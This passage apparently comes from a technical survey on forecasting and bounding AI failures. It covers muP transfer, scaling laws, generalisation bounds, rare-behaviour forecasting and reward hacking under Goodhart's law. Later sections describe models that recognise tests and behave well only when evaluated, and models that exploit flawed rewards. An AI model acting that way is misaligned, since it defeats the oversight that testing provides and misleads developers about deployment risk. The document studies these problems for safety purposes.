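Yang and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They searched for settings on a model of width 256 with about 40 million parameters, and the search used 7% as much compute as the full run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a copy they trained with the original settings. But the two runs differed in more than their settings. The copy used a different form of attention by mistake, and the muP run kept diverging for numerical reasons until they trained it at higher precision than the copy.

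Their translation experiment is better evidence. They tuned a model at a quarter of the target width, so they could try 64 combinations of settings with the compute that five would take at full size. The median quality score was 35.33 with the transferred settings and 35.00 with direct tuning. When they copied the small model's settings to the full-size model without muP, training diverged.

Yang and colleagues don't claim that every setting transfers. The best values for settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay (which shrinks the weights a little at each step), depend on the amount of data as well as model size. The best size for the starting weights also transferred poorly between networks with different numbers of layers.

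### How much of this the theory explains

Critics of deep learning theory have objected that nobody needs infinite-width mathematics to find this rule, and they are partly right. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) recovers muP at every layer from a simple requirement on how much each layer's weight matrix may stretch its input and how much one update may change that. An engineer could derive most of muP by counting terms, as in the small network above. The infinite-width theory also shows that only two kinds of behaviour are possible, which an engineer would not learn from the recipe alone. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a blogger who had criticised Simon and colleagues' paper wrote that parts of the infinite-width work had turned out to be much more interesting than expected.

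More seriously, the derivation assumes conditions that real runs don't meet. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) lists the mismatches. The theory holds the number of training steps fixed while the width goes to infinity, but practical runs take far more steps than the network has units in a layer. The theory also assumes that weight updates line up fully with the signals passing through the network, and measurements show that they never do.

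To find out why muP works anyway, Kalra and Barkeshli compared it with a standard recipe that divides every layer's step size by the width. They trained Transformers with all 16 combinations of the four differences between the recipes, at widths from 128 to 2,048. The embedding layer accounted for most of muP's advantage. Dividing its step size by the width made training unstable, and the losses then fitted a smooth curve about three times worse. Restoring only the embedding layer's full step size made the standard recipe match muP. They do not fully explain the odd finding that a layer that learns too slowly makes training unstable. Their largest models had about a billion parameters, and they ran each configuration with only one random seed.

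The theory led engineers to a rule that works, but most of the rule's benefit over the standard recipe seems to come from one of its four changes. This may not matter to a designer who only wants the step size, but it should matter to someone who wants to cite the theory as the reason for trusting an unusual run, because the rule may work for a different reason than the one the theory gives.

Soufiane Hayou's *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves transfer for linear networks, a much simpler kind that can represent only straight-line relationships. In these networks, the best step size settles at a constant above zero as the width grows, but convergence at infinite width does not by itself mean that width 256 is wide enough. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites a finding that sharpness stays nearly the same across widths under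 muP. This would help to explain the transfer, since sharpness limits the stable step size.

Transfer is less reliable over long runs. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research finds that transfer works mainly early in training and that engineers must adjust weight decay to extend it. Kalra and Barkeshli found a related problem when they gave larger models proportionally more data, as laboratories usually do. Without weight decay, errors in the transferred step size mattered less as the models grew, but stronger weight decay removed most of this benefit.

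### Fitting a curve to the loss

Scaling laws need no theory of what happens inside the network. The best-known form predicts the loss *L* of a language model from its number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The other two terms are the cost of having a finite model and finite data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the five constants from several hundred training runs. They used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size their constants give

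$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94$$

(the terms add up to 1.94 before rounding). Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data from the published graphs and fitted the same formula again. The original constants did not fit the recovered data well, and the stated margins of error were implausibly narrow. The corrected constants make little difference to the prediction above but a lot of difference to the advice one draws from the formula:

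| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| *A* and *a* | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482 and 0.348 |
| *B* and *b* | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Further fall in loss from ten times the data | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Growth in best model size for 1,000 times the computation | 23-fold | 35-fold |

The last row assumes that the computation used in training is proportional to *N* times *D*. The best model size then grows as the computation raised to the power $b/(a+b)$, which is 0.45 for the original constants and 0.51 for the corrected ones. Two curves that nearly agree where the data lie can therefore imply quite different model sizes for a much larger run, and a good fit to past runs is not enough to choose between them.

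### Predicting the slope from the text itself

Deriving the exponents would help settle such disagreements. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this for the data exponent, when the model is large enough and trained long enough that only the amount of data limits performance.

They begin with two properties of a body of text. The first is that longer context makes the next token easier to predict, with the remaining uncertainty falling towards its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$, where *n* is the number of preceding tokens. The second is that the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as $n^{-\beta}$, where *n* is the distance between them.

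A model can use a connection only if its training data are plentiful enough to distinguish that connection from chance. With *P* tokens of data, the random error in a measured correlation is about $P^{-1/2}$. The furthest useful distance $n^*$ is where the correlation equals the error, so that $n^{*-\beta} = P^{-1/2}$, which gives $n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains there:

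$$L - L_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, they measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which predicts 0.141. Ten times more data should therefore remove about 35% of the excess loss on the stories and 28% on the articles. They trained small Transformers on both collections, and the measured slopes agreed with the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range they tested.

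This is progress, since nobody had previously predicted such an exponent for a modern language model on natural text. But Cagnetta and colleagues could not measure $\gamma$ by counting words, because long contexts almost never repeat. They estimated it from trained models, so the method still requires some training. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, which supports their view that $\gamma$ is a property of the text, not the network. The largest useful distance in their experiments was a few tens of tokens. Current commercial models can take in over 100,000 tokens at once, and the researchers say they do not know whether the account holds for contexts that long.

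### Abilities and reinforcement learning

Most tokens in a text have nothing to do with any particular ability, so engineers need a further step to get from predicted loss to a test score, and that step is less reliable than predicting the loss.

The scoring rule causes part of the trouble. Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer and receives credit only if every token is correct. If it gets each token right 50% of the time, independently, it scores about 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%, so steady improvement on single tokens looks like a sudden jump on the test. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps have this cause and disappear under a smoother measure. Forecasters can extrapolate the smoother measure and then convert it to a test score. For a dangerous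 ability, though, the jump in harm may be real, because a set of instructions may be useless until it is fully correct.

Some forecasts of abilities have succeeded. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the computation. The same report describes a trend that reversed. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger on a task about judging decisions by what people knew at the time, but GPT-4 did well.

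*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how test scores change with loss, and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could alter the pattern completely. An engineer who fits a curve to a few small models can't easily tell beforehand whether scores on a given test will scale predictably.

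A smooth average loss curve can also hide abrupt gains in particular skills. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and others in which such gains became visible only when the researchers separated the loss by type of example.

In reinforcement learning, designers extrapolate the reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on finding a curve that fits. Because a success rate can't rise for ever, they used an S-shape:

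$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^k}$$

Here *C* is the amount of computation used, $R_0$ the starting score, $R_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the amount of computation at which the score has made half its possible gain, and *k* the steepness of the curve. With a stable training recipe, the curve fitted to the earlier part of a run predicted the rest, including for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Recipes also differed in their ceilings, so one that leads early may fall behind later.

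The ceiling is hard to estimate before the curve begins to bend, as two invented recipes with *k* = 1 show. One can gain at most 30 points and reaches half of that at 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other can gain at most 60 and reaches half at 2,000. After 100 GPU-hours the gains are 2.7 and 2.9 points, a difference that noise could easily hide. After 10,000 they are 27 and 50. The prediction also covers only the score used in training, so a system that had learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring could follow the curve perfectly.

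### Forecasting unsafe behaviour from smaller models

The clearest attempt to forecast a safety-relevant property is a study of memorisation, in which a model reproduces passages of its training data word for word. This matters if the data contain private information. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the passages a small model memorised could predict which ones a 12-billion-parameter model would memorise. It used a family of models trained on the same data in the same order.

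About 96% of the passages memorised by the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, were also memorised by the largest. But they made up only about a fifth of everything the largest model memorised. Even a model with 6.9 billion parameters, more than half the size of the largest, identified only about four fifths of it. A developer using the smallest model to predict memorisation would therefore have had few false alarms but missed most of the memorised passages, and for privacy, missing a passage is worse than a false alarm. Partly trained checkpoints of the largest model gave better forecasts than smaller finished models did, but a developer can get them only after starting the expensive run.

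In their 2026 paper, Biderman and colleagues also mention some work of this kind on social bias, but none on deception or reward hacking, which are harder to forecast this way. Memorisation occurs in models of every size, so researchers can measure it in small models and extrapolate to larger ones. But a small model may be unable to deceive anyone or to find the flaw in a scoring program. Its failure rate is then zero, and extrapolating from several such models gives zero at every size. In the maze example, if an agent is too weak to reach any door, we can't tell whether it is looking for doors or for red things. Forecasting rare failures is a somewhat different problem, since it usually means extrapolating from a few uses of one model to many uses of the same model.

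Yang and colleagues observed that muP is useful only because the best settings stop changing at a modest width while the function that the network computes keeps changing. If the small model already computed the same function as the large one, nobody would need to train the large one. They called it a theoretical puzzle that the settings stabilise before the function does, and left the explanation to future work. This is lucky for an engineer choosing a step size, but whether the large model will be safe depends on the function it computes, which is still changing at the small model's width.

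## Bounding how often a trained system will fail

Developers can run a trained model and count its failures. But users will give it far more inputs than developers can try, so developers have to estimate from the inputs they tried how often it will fail on the rest. Generalisation theorems do this using the training data, by bounding how much worse the model can do on new examples, while statistical tests use fresh trials. Both methods rely on nearly the same mathematics and nearly the same main assumption, that the inputs already seen are a random sample of those to come.

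### A limit from the training data

Suppose someone chooses a model before looking at any data and then checks it on *n* independent examples. The chance that its observed error rate falls below its true error rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 examples and a margin of 0.02, that chance is at most about 1 in 3,000.

This doesn't apply directly to a trained model, because training picked the model for doing well on those very examples. The usual remedy is a statement that holds for every model training could have picked. Before seeing the data, one fixes a code that describes each possible model in some number of bits *K*, arranged so that no description is the beginning of another. If $\delta$ is the total chance of being wrong that one will accept, a model with a *K*-bit description gets a share of $2^{-K}\delta$. The shares add up to no more than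 $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a model's share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a bound that holds for all the models at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use this form of the bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if it has a short description.

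For a model that compresses to 100 megabytes, *K* is 8 × 10⁸ bits. With 10¹¹ independent examples, the added term is about 0.05, so the true error is at most about five percentage points above the training error. With 10⁹ examples the term is 0.53, which makes the bound useless for a yes-or-no task, where random guessing is wrong half the time. The term shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so reducing it to one in a million would take about 3 × 10²⁰ examples.

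### Why large networks broke the older bounds

Older theorems relied on the flexibility of a whole class of models instead of the length of one model's description. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed experimentally why this fails for neural networks. They trained an image network with about 1.6 million parameters on the CIFAR-10 photographs, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. With the true labels, the network reached 100% accuracy on its training images and 85.75% on new images. With random labels and the same hyperparameters, it again reached 100% on its training images but only 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing achieves with ten classes.

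A bound that depends only on the network, the algorithm and the number of examples must be the same for both runs. The gap in the random run is about 90 points, so the bound must be at least that large, which makes it useless for the other run. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of flexibility, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. These networks fit them almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum and the resulting bound is trivial.

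Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the difference could be explained by regularisation, meaning measures such as weight decay that are meant to discourage memorising. Weight decay and randomly cropped images together raised the accuracy on new images only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and some networks memorised random labels even with regularisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains the difficulty with another possible answer, that training only ever reaches a small and simple set of models. If the set were that simple, the random labels should have produced a high training error, and they did not.

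The description-length bound can differ between the two runs. A model that reproduces 50,000 random labels has to encode them at about 3.3 bits each, so *K* is at least roughly 166,000. The added term is then 1.07, or more than 100%, so the bound gives no guarantee, which is correct for random labels. The true labels follow patterns, so a model that fits them may have a much shorter description, but someone has to find that description to get a better bound.

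Many researchers instead based their bounds on properties of the trained weights, such as how far they had moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds of this kind on a five-layer network that learned to read handwritten digits. As they increased the number of training examples *m*, the test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew as $m^{0.68}$. Ten times more data would therefore cut the error to about 37% of its previous value but make the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds grew because training on more data moved the weights further, which increased the measured complexity. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

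Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem lay in uniform convergence, the method behind all these bounds. It means showing that the gap between training error and true error is small for every model in a set at once. They built three artificial settings in which gradient descent finds only good models, with a true error of at most some small $\epsilon$, and proved that even for a set containing only these models, uniform convergence can't give a bound on the gap below $1-\epsilon$. The models separate the classes with a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has microscopic irregularities, so each model is wrong on some ordinary-looking dataset. A bound that covers every pairing of model and dataset has to allow for the worst pairing. The proof doesn't extend to training with explicit regularisation, and it doesn't show that real networks behave like the constructed ones. Still,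 it makes it unwise to assume that a better measure of the weights will be enough to produce a useful bound.

### Bounds for language models

Compressing a network before bounding its failure rate presumably removes much of the fine irregularity, but the guarantee then covers only the compressed version. Researchers have used compression to get "non-vacuous" bounds for language models, meaning bounds that are at least better than guessing.

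The formula requires independent samples, but the words in a document depend on one another. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore treated each document as one sample. This is legitimate but makes *n* small, so *K* must be small too. They trained a version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, restricting its weights to changes that a short list of numbers could describe. The bound on this compressed model's error in guessing the next token was 96.4%, compared with an error of 99.99% for random guessing. For GPT-2 trained in the ordinary way, the bound was 100%. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

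A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. Given the text so far, the model has an expected loss on the next token, averaged over the tokens that might follow. The actual loss differs from this, but the difference averages zero whatever text came before. A running total of such differences is called a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can drift, much as if the steps were independent. The researchers could therefore set *n* to 1.2 trillion, the number of tokens.

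With so much data, Lotfi and colleagues only had to round the weights of an existing model. At two bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA2 takes up about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ bits, and the formula adds roughly 0.06. For the 70-billion-parameter version it adds about 0.20. They report bounds on the next-token error of 47.5% for the smaller model and 58.3% for the larger one. The larger model predicts text better, but its guarantee is weaker because its description is ten times longer.

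These are real models that write good text, but the guarantee covers only other tokens that might have followed the same contexts. It doesn't cover contexts missing from the data, such as a user's new prompt. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the bounded quantity still tracks general ability. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, they found a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of that quantity and accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support, because almost any measure of quality improves with model size.

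Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the number of bits in the model's description per training token, multiplied by ln 2, the largest term in the new bound is proportional to $\mathcal{C}$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$. With 20 training tokens per parameter and three bits per parameter, $\mathcal{C}$ is about 1/9. Their worked example then runs as follows, in nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms):

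| Source of the gap | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Length of the description (1/9 × 11, the loss from random guessing) | 1.22 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| Protection against extremely bad predictions | 0.47 |
| Rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

Such a model has a training loss of around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats. At worst, the model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with 7 in training and 50,000 for a random guess. The bound improved with model size when Finzi and colleagues evaluated it on the Pythia family of open models.

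They also give a reason to expect further improvement. The information a model absorbs is at most roughly its excess loss, meaning loss above its final value, added up over training. In the Pythia models this total grew only about as fast as the square root of the amount of data, so the information per token should fall as models and datasets grow together. But the argument takes the shape of the loss curve as given.

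The larger problem for safety is that these bounds limit how badly a model predicts text, and a harmful answer can be an excellent prediction of text on the internet. Lotfi and colleagues found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the originals, because tuning for dialogue makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The chat version may still be safer to release. One could apply the same formula to the rate of harmful answers, but only after judging a very large sample of the model's answers, and the term added to the measured rate would still be several percentage points.

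### What a clean test shows

Fresh tests need far fewer examples because the model is already fixed when they begin, so its description length drops out of the formula. Ten thousand new trials give a margin of about 0.012, tighter than the 0.05 that 10¹¹ training examples gave for the 100-megabyte model. Tests are therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants a bound on the failure rate. The theorems are more useful for explaining why training produces a model that does well on new data.

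If a test finds no failures, the limit is tighter still. Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$. This falls to 5% when *pn* equals ln 20, or about 3. If *p* were above 3/*n*, the test would find no failures less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

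After 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000. For a system with 10⁸ uses a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far smaller, or zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million trials without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If an automatic judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. And it assumes that developers did not use the same trials to choose the model. If they picked the best of 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, the limit rises to (ln 1,000 + ln 20)/*n*, or only about 10/*n*, by the same reasoning that put *K* into the theorem. But if they retrain the model on its failures and then repeat the same tests, the new model depends on those tests and the formula gives no limit.

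### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Counting failures loses information, because a model that refuses a request nine times may comply on the tenth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, instead measured the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. They call this the query's elicitation probability. A few queries usually account for most of the risk, so they studied how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases.

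They used a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that floods and record temperatures also belong to. For many distributions, if *p* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then $-\log p$ falls as a power of *n* once *n* is large. Every tenfold increase in *n* then multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers have measured 1,000 queries and found the first two values below. The logarithm went from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and extending the pattern gives the rest:

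| Riskiest query in | $-\log_{10} p$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

An ordinary test that took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest values in each test set.

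The researchers tested the method by having a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used as few as 100 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. The remaining forecasts must therefore have missed by more than three powers of ten on average, although the absolute errors were small because most of the probabilities were tiny. Underestimates are the worse mistake for a developer deciding on a release, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

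Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence. This probability can be computed directly from the model, but it leaves out every other wording. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a key term in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. Their errors were smaller when they forecast how often a deploying company's instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking options, but they tested this only on synthetic multiple-choice questions. No forecast extended beyond a thousand times the size of the test set. A service with billions of queries would require a longer extrapolation, which nobody has checked.

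Plain sampling becomes impractical as a behaviour gets rarer, so testers can also search for failures deliberately. *PosteriorBench* (2026) is a set of tasks for comparing methods of finding likely transcripts that contain a rare behaviour. Such a search can show developers what a failure looks like and when it happens, but it is less useful for bounding how often it happens. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too unlikely ever to occur in use, and may also miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

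### When use differs from testing

All of these limits hold only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the inputs in the sample, though a difference of known size can be corrected for. Suppose that one use in a thousand is of a kind absent from testing. In the worst case the system fails on all of them, so the limit after 10,000 clean trials rises from 0.0003 to 0.0013, and the possible failures rise from 30,000 a day to 130,000. More testing on the original distribution cannot bring this below 100,000. The same correction applies to the theorems. In practice nobody knows the size of the difference, and it changes as users find new things to do with the system. People who want the system to misbehave also adapt their requests to what works, a case that Jones and colleagues leave to later research.

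No cleverer formula can fill this gap. If a system faces three new situations and either behaves well or fails in each, there are eight possible combinations of outcomes. If all eight are equally likely whatever happened in testing, any method of prediction gets on average one and a half of the three right, the same as tossing a coin. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, shows that every learning method has an accuracy of 50% on unseen examples when averaged over every possible way of labelling the data.

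Goldblum and colleagues object that the average covers all possible labellings, almost all of which are patternless and can't be compressed, whereas real data compress well. Neural networks also seem to favour simple patterns. Networks designed for photographs learned to predict airline delays from tables of figures, and even untrained language models with random weights assigned higher probability to simple number sequences. This is a good answer to the claim that machine learning can't work across many subjects. The researchers separate that claim from the question of how one trained model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

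A preference for simplicity may not help answer that question. In the maze with red doors, "reach something red" is at least as simple as "reach the door". *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) concludes from such ambiguities that standard testing is not enough to assure the safety of widely used general systems. To draw conclusions about untested inputs, a developer needs some reason to think that one solution is more likely than the other, and that depends on which one training selects.

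### When the model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises tests creates a special kind of distribution shift. The test may match real use in every way its designers thought of and still contain some cue, such as an oddly convenient opportunity to cheat. If the model behaves differently when it detects the cue, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

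How much this matters depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised a fifth of them at random, 8,000 of the 10,000 trials would still count, and the limit would rise only from 3 to about 3.8 in 10,000. The danger is greater if the model recognises the situations in which it would otherwise fail. Suppose it fails in one real use out of 1,000, but in testing it recognises 99% of the situations that would cause a failure and behaves well in them. Its failure rate in tests is then one in 100,000, and there is a 90% chance that 10,000 trials will show no failures. The tester would report a limit of 30,000 failures a day for a system that produces 100,000. More trials of the same kind would push the reported limit further below the true rate.

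Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI measured this awareness of evaluation in 2025. In one experimental run, the measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. A single run cannot show how common such a rise is. The real rate could also be higher than the measured one, because a model might recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial release. They also suggest applying their forecasts to a system already in use, where the inputs are real. A hundred million monitored uses without a failure would put the limit at 3 in 100 million for as long as the uses stay the same. But the developer can get that evidence only by exposing people to the system, so it doesn't help if even one failure would be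 unacceptable.

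## Deciding how hard to optimise an imperfect reward

Developers usually can't write down exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to score highly with the reward model. This training itself causes distribution shift because it changes the language model's answers, and the reward model may be wrong about the new answers even if it was accurate about the old ones. A higher score usually means better answers only up to a point, so the developer has to decide where to stop.

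Economists know the problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. In machine learning, the problem is called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that judges the office to be clean because it has closed its eyes.

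### How a score and a goal come apart

Noise is the mildest cause of error in a reward. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same variance. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, because on average half of the score is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that expected quality is the score multiplied by the quality's share of the total variance. High scores therefore overstate quality, but this kind of noise is never a reason to stop optimising, because expected quality keeps rising with the score.

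A reward model can also be wrong about what makes an answer good. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Training then produces padding, which raises the score without making the answer more informative. Alternatively, length may improve answers within the range of the reward model's training data but stop helping beyond it. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

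The proxy may also leave out things people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several features that people value, only some of which the proxy includes. Resources are limited, so raising one feature eventually means lowering another, and each feature has a lowest possible value. They prove that if optimisation settles at a state that is best for the proxy, every omitted feature has fallen to its minimum. Otherwise the system could still raise its score by lowering an omitted feature slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

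One of their examples is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, their squares can add up to at most 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the first two features start at 1 and the others at 7, and none can go below zero, optimisation could go like this:

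| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. Gaining the last 1% of the proxy score then lowers the true utility by about 12%.

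Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted feature can fall far enough. It assumes that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that this excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail under those too. The theorem also applies only if the omitted feature's minimum is low enough, which it may not be.

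Neth suggests a different condition, which can hold even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The condition is that some feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and any possible state in which it reaches its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy to the end must then leave people worse off than doing nothing. The condition seems reasonable for most things worth having. But both theorems concern the long run and don't show when the decline begins, which a developer needs to know.

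### Why no proxy is safe at every strength

A developer would never have to stop if raising the proxy could not lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues asked when this is possible. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, perhaps at random, and $J_1$ and $J_2$ are its expected returns under two rewards. The rewards are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

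Their example is a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, and the owner disagrees. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom never contradicts the owner if the robot always either cleans a given room or doesn't. But if the robot can act at random, it could clean only the attic, and only half the time, which scores 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's values. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's values. The rankings conflict, so this proxy is hackable too.

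Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the robot can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Expected return is a linear function of these frequencies, so if we picture policies as points on a plane, those with equal true reward lie on parallel lines, and so do those with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, we can start at any policy and move along its line of equal true reward in the direction that raises the proxy. We can then step sideways towards lower true reward, by little enough to keep most of the proxy gain. The new policy has a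 higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the first, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

This argument works only if policies can be varied in every direction. That is still possible among policies that are nearly the best for the proxy, so the theorem applies to them too. It isn't possible within a finite list of policies, and for such lists there are always unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

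Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict, because it counts conflicts that training would never run into. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little that the dishwashing reward undervalues doing so. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves the much narrower result that its corrected rewards are unhackable when only two policies are compared, the best policy for the corrected reward and a reference policy. The original theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't imply that any particular training run will go wrong.

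### A stopping rule with a proof

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used the same picture in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to work out when to stop training. The possible frequencies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a face, then along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by at most an angle $\theta$ of less than 90°, the true reward rises until the policy reaches the first face.

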